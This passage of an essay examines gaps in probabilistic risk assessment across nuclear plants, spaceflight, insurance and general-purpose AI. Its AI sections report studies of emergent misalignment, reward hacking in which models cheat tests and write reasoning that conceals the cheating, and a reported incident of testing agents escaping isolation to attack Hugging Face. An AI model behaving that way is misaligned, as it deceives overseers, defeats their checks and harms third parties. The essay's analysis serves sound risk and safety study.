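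A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not depend on the first. In a safety study of the Geneva collider, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes it made would decay. They then argued that if black holes were stable, they would have to shed their electric charge to be dangerous, and could not. If both points were wrong, they argued, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars. The three arguments are stronger together, but they all come from the same two physicists, who might have made a mistake that affects more than one.

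### Is a single number justified?

All four methods produce a number, but some people think no number is warranted. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that risk, where people can work out the odds or measure them in similar cases, differs in kind from uncertainty, where there are no similar cases to count. Another economist, G. L. S. Shackle, objected to categories like row N + 1 because nobody can know what probability to give possibilities they have not imagined. He proposed ranking outcomes by how surprising they would be. These rankings do not have to add up to 1, so people can add a newly discovered possibility without taking anything away from the others.

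Imprecise probability is a less drastic alternative. The analyst keeps every probability that the evidence allows and reports the range. For the three analysts in the first table, the frequency of unlisted overflows runs from 1 in 10,020 years to 1 in 30. At the earlier costs, the average overflow does £5.18 million of damage, so the expected loss is between about £520 and £173,000 a year. A safeguard that prevents all such overflows is worth buying at £300 a year and not at £200,000, whichever analyst is right. At £10,000 a year, the range is too wide to show whether it is worth buying.

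A Bayesian would reply that the company must still decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it declines to pay £10,000, it is acting as though unlisted overflows happen less than once in about 520 years, and it would do better to examine that belief than to deny it. Kaplan and Garrick agree, because they see probability as the tool for situations where data are lacking. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the *Challenger* engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and argues that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough and contested estimates.

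The Bayesian can also combine the three analysts' estimates. If the analysts start with equal weight and the 20 quiet years then count slightly against the pessimist, the combined frequency is about 1 in 146 years. The expected loss is about £35,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth £10,000. But over 70% of the combined frequency comes from the pessimist's estimate, and nobody can say why that analyst should start with a third of the weight rather than a tenth.

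The Bayesians seem to be right that a choice commits the company to one side of a threshold, though it doesn't commit it to a particular frequency. A report that gave only "1 in 146 years" would hide how much that figure depends on the weights. Publishing the range with the combined figure lets readers see this.

### How the US nuclear regulator treats the gap

The NRC often has to make decisions from incomplete risk assessments. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides uncertainty due to lack of knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, model uncertainty concerns the choice between competing ways of representing something, and completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic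 Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) trace this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

Drouin and colleagues split completeness uncertainty into omissions analysts know about and those they do not. For example, a plant may not have modelled earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also leave out the effects of ageing equipment or of how a plant is organised, because they have no agreed method for including them.

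For a known omission, the plant's operator can extend the analysis, limit the proposed change so that the omission does not affect it, or show that the missing part is too small to matter. Showing this sometimes requires no calculation, as with avalanches at a plant in a desert. Otherwise, the operator can use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and a frequency at least as high as the real one. For example, an analyst might assume that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out.

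One of the rules is that analysts should not dismiss a scenario at the outset because operators might recover from it. Another is that they cannot dismiss a hazard merely because the plant meets its design requirements.

A bounding analysis can cover behaviour nobody has imagined, if a listed failure triggers it. If the tank's analyst assumes that every controller failure ends in an overflow, the estimated overflow frequency is 0.1 a year. This estimate covers the override and anything else an operator might do after the controller fails. But it is a thousand times the calculated figure and about 20 times the true one, so the company may find it too pessimistic to use.

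The impact is harder to bound in this way. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. Before Three Mile Island, an expert who could not believe trained operators would throttle working emergency pumps would have excluded that outcome from the bound.

The NRC does not ask for a probability for omissions that nobody knows about. Drouin and colleagues leave these to other methods, such as safety margins, and the NRC also mentions monitoring, feedback and corrective action in its summary of the guidance. This avoids inventing a number, but the regulator still has to compare the calculated risk with a limit. When the result is no more than about a tenth of the limit, NRC staff require less justification and generally do not audit the risk model.

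A margin of a factor of ten is generous for ordinary errors in failure rates, but it would not have been enough for the tank. If the limit had been one overflow in 1,000 years, the calculated frequency of one in 10,000 years would have been a tenth of the limit, while the true frequency was five times the limit.

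## What changes when the machine is a general-purpose AI system?

The tank's controller did one job, and its engineers could write down what it should do at every fuel level. Nobody can write an equally complete description for a general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model that produces text and computer code on request. One firm may use the model to answer customers' letters, while another lets it operate other software as an agent, taking a series of actions without a person approving each one.

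Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works best when the machine has a bounded task, its failures can be listed, its components stay the same, and it has a relevant record of past failures. General-purpose AI weakens all four assumptions, though analysts can still draw an event tree for it.

### Where the assumptions weaken

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risk of a general model without saying where and how people will use it, because it has too many possible applications. She proposes borrowing from driverless cars the idea of an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the system should work. This seems practical for a company that uses a model only to sort invoices, but it is much harder for the developer who sells the same model to everyone. In *Open Problems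 in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on the prompt, the tools connected to them and the other systems they interact with. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Listing failures is also harder because a language model can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas people could see the tank overflow. An event tree for a model that drafts legal letters might contain the branch "the lawyer notices the mistake". If the mistake is an invented court case with a plausible name, the quality of the writing makes the lawyer less likely to notice it.

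Hardware failure rates come from random faults in parts whose functions are known. Khlaaf contrasts these faults with software failures, which are systematic, meaning the cause stays in the design until somebody changes it. She concludes that hardware techniques such as fault trees are unsuitable for AI. That seems too strong, because a fault tree can include any event that has a probability, including human error. Language models also vary their answers at random, so testers can measure how often one fails on a fixed set of questions. But the measured rate applies only to those questions and that version of the model.

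A popular model does build up a long record quickly. If the chat service in the earlier example had 30 million conversations in a year without harm, the 3/n rule would put the chance of harm below 1 in 10 million per conversation. No rocket will ever have a record like that. But the provider may replace the model or connect it to new tools before the year is over, and the record counts only the harm that somebody noticed. (The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, since it also assumes a source that does not change.)

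### What 22 experts could and could not establish

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the obstacles to quantitative risk estimates. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI systems.

Their concern about completeness is that any model covers only a few of a vast number of scenarios, so many current methods may give no more than a lower bound on the risk. A missing scenario can only add to the total, but the published number is not necessarily a lower bound. If experts judged the listed scenarios ten times too likely, the total could be above the true risk.

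Jackson and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating a model's inputs as independent. They expect AI capabilities in particular to rise together, so a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

The workshop's participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Analysts can check a model of flood losses against flood records, but the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how much the result changes when the inputs vary, and testing single steps in controlled trials, for example by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI system's help. Such checks can reveal a bad estimate but are unlikely to reveal a missing scenario, because analysts can only test the steps they have listed.

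They also recommend building several risk models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and having more confidence in results that agree. This would help when the inputs are disputed, but agreement is weaker evidence that the models haven't left something out. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately and still made some of the same mistakes, and risk modellers who read the same papers may well omit the same scenario.

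Jackson and colleagues support all of this with argument, not experiments, and some of them devised the proposals they compare. The workshop is good evidence of which problems specialists consider unsolved, but not of how large an error those problems cause. Some experiments on secondary behaviour come closer to measuring that error.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of specialised examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

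As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on nearly identical vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course. The harmful answers largely disappeared. The insecure code therefore could not have been the whole cause, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

An analyst listing this model's failure modes might have written "produces insecure code" and given the effect as "customers' software is easy to attack". From that entry, the analyst would have had no reason to check the model's opinions on dictators.

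Another model rated the answers for harmfulness, and for coherence so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The choice of event matters here as much as it did under the EU AI Act.

Even if each answer had only an independent 6% chance of being misaligned, 50 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was. Testers would therefore not need the enormous samples that Butler and Finelli worried about, but they would need a reason to ask a coding model about something other than code.

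Later work supports the effect but makes its size less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring it, cites studies that found it across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the training adjusted only a tiny add-on to the model. On the other hand, Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the code and got a different pattern:

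| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 out of 400 |
| Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| The same code, presented as teaching material | 4.5% to 8.0% |

Both kinds of training produced some misaligned answers. The control no longer protected the model and may even have done slightly worse. An analyst who concluded from the first experiment that honest labelling removes the problem would have been wrong about this model.

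Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment. When Rao and colleagues controlled for response length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared. A developer relying on it as a safeguard would have overestimated how well it worked.

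Misalignment also varies from one question to the next. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted some of this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This suggests that testers might learn where to look for misalignment, although the predictions covered only questions that someone had already written.

### A common cause inside the model

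Researchers still disagree about why a narrow lesson spreads so widely. Nadaf tested one explanation by checking whether different subjects share a pattern of internal activity. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model process identical text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in internal activity between the two runs was partly the same across four unrelated subjects, including code.

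Nadaf then blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% without the block and zero with it. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers without any harmful training.

In PRA terms, this looks like a common cause. A risk assessment may list code and medical advice separately, and different teams may test them, but both may depend on the same part of the model. Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This produced more misalignment than the merged effects of separate training runs could explain, so adding up the risk from each dataset would have underestimated the total.

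All of this comes from one model. The block also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have kept the model from learning that behaviour at all, not just from generalising it.

### Cheating in training

Fine-tuning on bad examples is a deliberate fault, but similar faults can arise by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of these in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward is for passing a test, the model may learn to trick the test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Anthropic team gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on coding tasks where they worked. After the model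 learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding.

Outsiders could not check this directly because they did not have Anthropic's models or training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the instructions described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the tricks. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled.

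In the first version, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The table covers two training runs for each. The last column is calculated from the published scores, which match a plain average of six tests.

| Model and run | Average misalignment, six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | Average without that test |
|---|---|---|---|
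| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

If the researchers had left out this one test, the worst run in the table would have looked like the best. The two runs of the smaller model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet their results on that test also differed greatly, so an estimate from one run would poorly predict the next.

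The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the overall difference was less clear in the smaller model's first run because the control had also drifted towards misalignment. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before they had any opportunity to cheat. Anthropic had not found this effect. One model became significantly less misaligned when the researchers combined the documents with the instructions. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating can lead to severe misbehaviour in some tests, but not consistently.

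Some training runs in the same study included a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Models trained this way still cheated, but the reasoning they wrote out described an honest attempt at the task. They were also less misaligned in the other tests. A developer who looked only at those tests would consider the penalty an improvement, even though it made reading the model's reasoning a less reliable way to catch cheating.

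In the later study *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that their starting model never showed a particular harmful behaviour before it learned to cheat. They call the cheating a plausible cause, which is fair given that the evidence is a before-and-after comparison. Some of them had worked on the Anthropic study, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

These experiments show that a fault in one area of training can produce misbehaviour in another. The rates vary with the model, the data, the questions and sometimes the random start, so they do not provide a β for a cascade model or a percentage to add to a risk estimate. A developer can still measure the change in the model it plans to release. A single safety score after training would mix new faults with old ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends comparing each model before and after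 fine-tuning, on several kinds of misbehaviour, alongside a harmless fine-tune of the same type.

### Many agents at once

Failures can spread between copies of a model as well as within one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating.

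An estimate based on testing agents one at a time would have missed how they influence each other. Suppose, for illustration, that such tests had found a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent would leave its task. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one leaves is 70%, and the expected number is 1.2. But if 700 join whenever one begins, the expected number is about 490. Both calculations use the same figure for a single agent, and more tests of isolated agents would make that figure more precise without revealing this influence.

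It would be just as wrong to divide 700 by 1,200 and conclude that an agent has a 58% chance of misbehaving, because the agents influenced each other. For many purposes their misbehavior was one event, like the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima. To estimate how often such a group misbehaves, testers would have to run many separate groups.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce from its components alone. It explores this through invented scenarios, including one in which AI agents that trade electricity copy each other until prices become unstable. These scenarios can prompt an analyst to consider interactions, but they are not measurements. The Hugging Face incident is a single real case. It happened during an evaluation, the stage at which developers are supposed to measure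 risk, so an assessment that starts at release would miss incidents like this one.

### Four proposals for estimating AI risk

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to make the list of hazards as broad as possible. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using the method go through a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to do, and the areas of society it could affect. For each entry, they ask what harm could result if the system is good at it and if it is bad at it, then trace the consequences forwards and backwards. The list works rather like the guidewords of a HAZOP, and similar prompts would probably have helped with the tank.

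The assessors then choose a probability band instead of an exact figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the suggested formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If each of the three factors is known only to within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Bands show this uncertainty. However, the middle factor fits a criminal using a chatbot better than a model whose training has made it harmful without anyone misusing it. Assessors record their assumptions and uncertainties, but they assign no probability to behaviour that the prompts do not bring to mind. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, and they do not cite a comparison of the method's estimates with later harm.

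Murray and colleagues instead choose a small number of representative scenarios and estimate each in detail. For a cyberattack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs £100,000. The expected loss is £1 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to ten and the success rate to 4%, the expected loss rises to £6 million, even though no factor more than doubles.

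The inputs come mostly from structured interviews in which experts give a best guess and a range. They also judge how each input would change with a model's score on a standard test. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

Murray and colleagues say in one place that their method is designed to map all possible risk scenarios, and in another that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled. The second is closer to what they do. They do not claim to cover diffuse risks that cascade over time, which would exclude many of the longer chains of failure in human-machine systems. They say that extensive use on cyberattacks has validated the method, but acknowledge that data on actual harm from AI are too scarce for easy empirical validation. One advantage of the method is that its estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold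 increase in damage and the damage does not rise, people will know to review the model.

Because few experts know both AI and, say, biological weapons, Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. If the two systems share a blind spot, a scenario could be left out of both the list of known dangers and the assessment.

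Bayesian networks can handle dependence better. They use arrows to connect each variable to the ones that affect it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI system has strong programming skills. It completes each of two steps in an attack 80% of the time if it has those skills and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each step on its own then has a 45% chance of success. Multiplying the two chances gives about 20% for both steps, but the network gives 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 33%, because it accounts for both steps depending on the same skills.

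Jackson and colleagues have proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks exceeds a limit. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they need extensions to represent an operator whose habits change in response to the machine's errors and in turn change which errors get through. The network leaves out any behaviour that nobody listed, and omitting an arrow amounts to claiming that one thing does not directly affect another. Jackson and colleagues say that this proposal, too, would need continuing validation.

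Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, instead monitor the system after release. Their model predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and treats the difference as a surprise. It then estimates whether the data, the hardware or the AI model is the likely source, updates itself, and can restrict that part.

Of these proposals, CENTRY depends least on a list of scenarios, because a surprise does not have to match one. But it does not observe harm directly, so it could flag something new but harmless and miss a harmful habit that is predictable, such as an operator ignoring the same alarm every day. It also cannot detect a behaviour until it begins. The Cruise robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, which would have left very little time to react.

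Banerjee and Raju treat total risk as the sum of data, hardware and model risk. They call this a working approximation and count any interactions within one of the three parts. They leave out human oversight, outside tools and other AI systems, which are possible additions for later versions. Most of the secondary behaviour that caused trouble in the tank and at Hugging Face involved these omitted factors. CENTRY's guarantees are theorems that hold under stated assumptions, and an illustrative example shows how it works. Neither the theorems nor the example can establish whether a real system would satisfy those assumptions.

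### When many firms depend on one model

Even an accurate risk estimate for one company can mislead an insurer that covers a thousand. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined which AI risks are insurable in *Understanding AI risk*. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he found that AI can cause losses without an attack, for example through wrong predictions or weak oversight, and that one failure could hit many firms and sectors at once because they depend on the same models.

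Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million to an AI failure in a given year. On average, it would pay £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total would exceed £20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use. Each firm still has about a 1% chance of a loss each year, and the insurer's average yearly payout is still about £10 million. But about once in 1,000 years on average, all the firms claim together and the insurer owes £1 billion. There is a 98% chance that this will not happen in a given 20 years, so the insurer's records over that time would probably look the same as if the failures were independent.

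Insurers may also carry this risk without having priced it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between policies that cover AI losses explicitly, policies that exclude them, and "silent" exposures. An ordinary liability policy that never mentions AI could be a silent exposure. If many holders of such policies depend on the same model, the insurer's own risk assessment is missing that shared dependence.

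Incident databases are of limited help in quantifying these risks. Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on which of four databases he used. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the count by 3.7 and the higher by 11. He warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage, and he cautions against reading the counts as estimates of insured losses. For instance, if the use of AI doubled in a year while incidents rose by 62%, incidents per use would have fallen by about a fifth.

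In one of the databases, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This is a reason to investigate oversight, but it does not show that adding a supervisor would halve the harm, because unsupervised systems may also do more dangerous work.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US national database of AI incidents based on aviation's confidential reporting system. For insurers, the most useful detail in each report might be the name and version of the model involved, since without it they cannot tell whether failures at a hundred firms were unrelated or came from the same fault in one model.

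Eling considers some AI risks insurable, such as operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. He considers failures that affect many organisations at once much harder to insure, and recommends narrow cover with conservative limits. With limits of £1 million each, 1,000 policies can cost the insurer no more than £1 billion, but the insured firms still bear any losses above their limits. The insurer could reduce its maximum loss further by restricting how many of its clients rely on the same model, but a client may not know which model its software supplier uses.

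## How can people decide when the total risk is not known?

An insurer can reduce its largest possible loss by limiting how many of its clients rely on one AI model, even if it doesn't know how likely the model is to fail. Many other safety decisions also depend only on which option is better, or whether one is good enough, and people may be able to judge that from an incomplete risk estimate.

### What an incomplete estimate is good for

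In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) concedes that quantitative risk assessments deal poorly with mistaken actions during an accident and leave out safety culture, meaning an organisation's habits and priorities. He defends them on the grounds that the uncertainties exist whether or not anyone does the analysis, and that engineers who avoid numbers still judge probability without quantifying it.

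Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear experts believed that severe core damage was extremely rare and would always be catastrophic. The study's analysts estimated that it would happen once every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than the experts had expected, and found that the consequences would often be milder. Although their list of possible accidents had gaps, it corrected beliefs the experts had formed without one.

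Apostolakis also describes an analysis of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using failure modes and effects analysis had found 313 scenarios and marked 106 of them as critical. When analysts assigned probabilities, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the calculated chance of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not among the 106.

Paté-Cornell gives a similar example from anaesthesia. Hospitals were most worried about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol, but she and her colleagues found that ordinary distraction and incompetence contributed more to the risk. They estimated that recertifying anaesthetists would reduce severe accidents by 23% to 29%, and that limiting their hours would reduce them by 6%. Unusually, the analysts already knew the overall rate of severe accidents from statistics, about 1 in 10,000 operations, so they only had to divide it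 among causes.

Her study of the Shuttle's heat shield had no such check. It put the risk from the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per mission and discussed several remedies, including better attachment of the foam on the external tank. NASA adopted some of the remedies but not the one for the foam, and foam from the tank destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. One reviewer had rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant missions already lost to tile failures. But the case for fixing the foam did not depend on 1 in 1,000 being exactly right.

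### When a missing risk reverses a ranking

Comparing two designs is harder than finding weaknesses in one. Suppose analysts calculate 0.0001 overflows a year for tank design A and 0.0003 for design B.

| Unlisted overflows per year | Total for A | Total for B | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | A |
| 0.005 in both designs | 0.0051 | 0.0053 | A |
| 0.005 in A only | 0.0051 | 0.0003 | B |

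The ranking reverses only if A's unlisted risk exceeds B's by more than 0.0002 overflows a year, the gap between the calculated figures. In the second row, both designs are far more dangerous than the analysts think, but choosing A still prevents 0.0002 overflows a year. At the earlier average of £5.18 million per overflow, that saves about £1,000 a year, the same as if the analysts had listed every risk.

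The third row could describe a design A with an elaborate control panel that lets operators override the shutdown, and a design B without one. The company can suspect that one design has more unlisted risk, without estimating that risk for either, if it has more shared sensors, newer technology or more ways for people to intervene. In that case, a small advantage in that design's calculated figures means very little.

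### Risk-informed decisions

Apostolakis insists that responsible organisations make "risk-informed, not risk-based" decisions, which means they consider the calculated risk alongside other inputs instead of deciding on that figure alone.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) applies this to operators who want to change a plant or the way they run it. The NRC expects a proposed change to satisfy five principles:

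- It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having successive layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins, such as the gap between the pressure a pipe normally carries and the pressure that would burst it.
- Any increase in calculated risk is small.
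- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators remove any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It chose a stricter policy because the analysis was uncertain and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

Defence in depth can protect against behaviour that nobody listed in advance. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and its designers did not need to foresee that operators would throttle the emergency pumps. But a layer does not help if the harm can bypass it. According to Apostolakis, the Reactor Safety Study identified an important path, missed by traditional safety analysis, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. This is a good argument for combining defence in depth with a list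 of possible accidents, since the list can reveal ways around the layers.

In *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (2020), Nathan Siu, an NRC adviser speaking for himself, imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve the wings of feathers and wax that Daedalus makes in the Greek myth. No regulations apply, there is no defence in depth, and the safety margin is unknown and depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Daedalus has considered the dangers of flying too high or too low, but not turbulence. Someone could monitor the flight, but the other inputs to the decision are so weak that a low calculated risk would not be a good reason to approve the wings.

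This approach makes decisions less transparent. When Apostolakis wrote, no formal method existed for combining the inputs, so the decision depended on judgement. Two regulators could agree on every input and still reach opposite decisions, and an outsider might find it hard to tell which was wrong.

How much a decision relies on the calculated risk can also change. Part 53, an optional US licensing route for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It gives designers more flexibility based on risk analyses. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the rule still requires defence in depth but makes safety margins flexible. If applicants use that flexibility to reduce margins, they will rely more on calculation for the reactors with the shortest operating records.

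### Adding a numerical margin

Project managers routinely hold money in reserve because costs tend to exceed estimates. The Space Shuttle program, for example, cost about 4.6 times its original estimate. Benjamin and colleagues point out that space and nuclear organisations have not traditionally required a similar reserve for the probability of an accident, and they propose one.

The calculation is simple. If actual risk is usually K times calculated risk, the calculated figure must be no higher than the limit divided by K. With a limit of 1 in 100 per flight, and experience suggesting that actual risk is three to five times the calculated risk, analysts need to calculate a risk between 1 in 300 and 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues suggest different multipliers for different projects, based mainly on the launch records described earlier. (They subtract 1 from each, to give the extra risk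 alone.)

| Type of system | Actual ÷ calculated risk | Calculated risk needed for a limit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or equivalent, with the risk levelling off | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| New, but with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, and no major new technology | About 2 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | About 3 | 1 in 300 |
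| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 5 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Choosing the row is awkward because it depends partly on whether safety comes before cost. Apostolakis observes that managers of hazardous facilities say safety comes first, but that experience shows this is not always true.

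Benjamin and colleagues do not claim that the multipliers apply everywhere. Most of their data come from spaceflight. They assume that the multipliers are applied to a full risk assessment rather than a partial one, and that omitted risk rises and falls with calculated risk. The second assumption is reasonable when a remedy for one risk also reduces others. After the *Columbia* accident, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped it find damage from meteoroids.

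The tank's risks do not follow this pattern. Multiplying its calculated overflow frequency of 0.0001 a year by five gives 0.0005, about a tenth of the true frequency. If the site then buys a shutdown system ten times as reliable, the multiplied figure falls to 0.00005, about a hundredth of the true frequency, so the margin shrinks even though the risk it was meant to cover remains.

A fixed multiplier can also penalise a careful team. Suppose a team calculates a risk of 1 in 500, which just meets the limit when multiplied by five. It then searches harder and finds another scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk rises to 3 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit when multiplied by five. A team that stopped searching earlier would have had the same system approved. The multiplier ought to fall as the list of scenarios becomes more complete, but nobody knows by how much.

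These problems make it hard to justify borrowing a multiplier from other systems when there are no similar ones, as with a hospital's new AI assistant. A margin of five is still better than none, but it is a policy choice and should not be reported as a measurement.

Some analysts instead make pessimistic assumptions about particular scenarios, which Siu warns can distort the ranking. Nuclear analysts often assume that losing all electrical power means core damage, and in one calculation for an American plant, the damage begins after an hour if nobody intervenes. Siu compares that hour with the 19, 52 and 89 hours at the three damaged Fukushima reactors. Assuming core damage can make a power loss look more important than other scenarios, and it gives planners little reason to consider what a crew could do in those hours. It is better to rank scenarios with realistic figures and add the margin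 to the total.

### Measures that work without a total

A company with 200 tanks could install a new control system on ten of them first. Any fault could then affect only ten tanks, and the company would probably notice a fault that appears every few weeks before installing the system on the other 190. Secondary behaviour is harder to catch, because ten tanks have only about one controller failure a year between them. The company should therefore decide when to expand the trial by how many failures the system has been through, not by how much time has passed. It could cause some failures deliberately in drills, though operators who expect a drill may be more careful than usual. A small trial would also miss behaviour that requires many copies of a system, such as the coordination among the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

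Limiting the possible harm also allows analysts to use a less detailed model, as Siu (2021) notes in *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class*. If the site held so little fuel that no overflow could cost more than £1 million, the average cost would be at most £100,000 a year, even if every controller failure caused an overflow. The owner could use that bound without knowing why the overflows happened, but it would stop being valid if the site gradually began storing more fuel.

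Reducing coupling gives people time to catch a mistake and makes it harder for damage to spread. If the tank fills slowly, the level might take five hours instead of ten minutes to rise from the high-level switch to the brim, and the next shift could notice an override that the first operator thought was right. Wider spacing between tanks would also contain a fire, whatever started it. But the next shift may trust the same stuck display, and a busy site may later speed up filling because the spare time seems wasteful.

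Reversible actions protect against wrong decisions if somebody discovers the mistake soon enough. The Cruise robotaxi could have stayed where it was and moved later, but it could not undo the dragging. However, people can also reverse a safeguard. The tank's override lets operators undo a false shutdown, and on one of the 737 MAX flights the electric trim was apparently on again after the crew had switched it off. An override that expires after two minutes would be safer than one that lasts until somebody cancels it.

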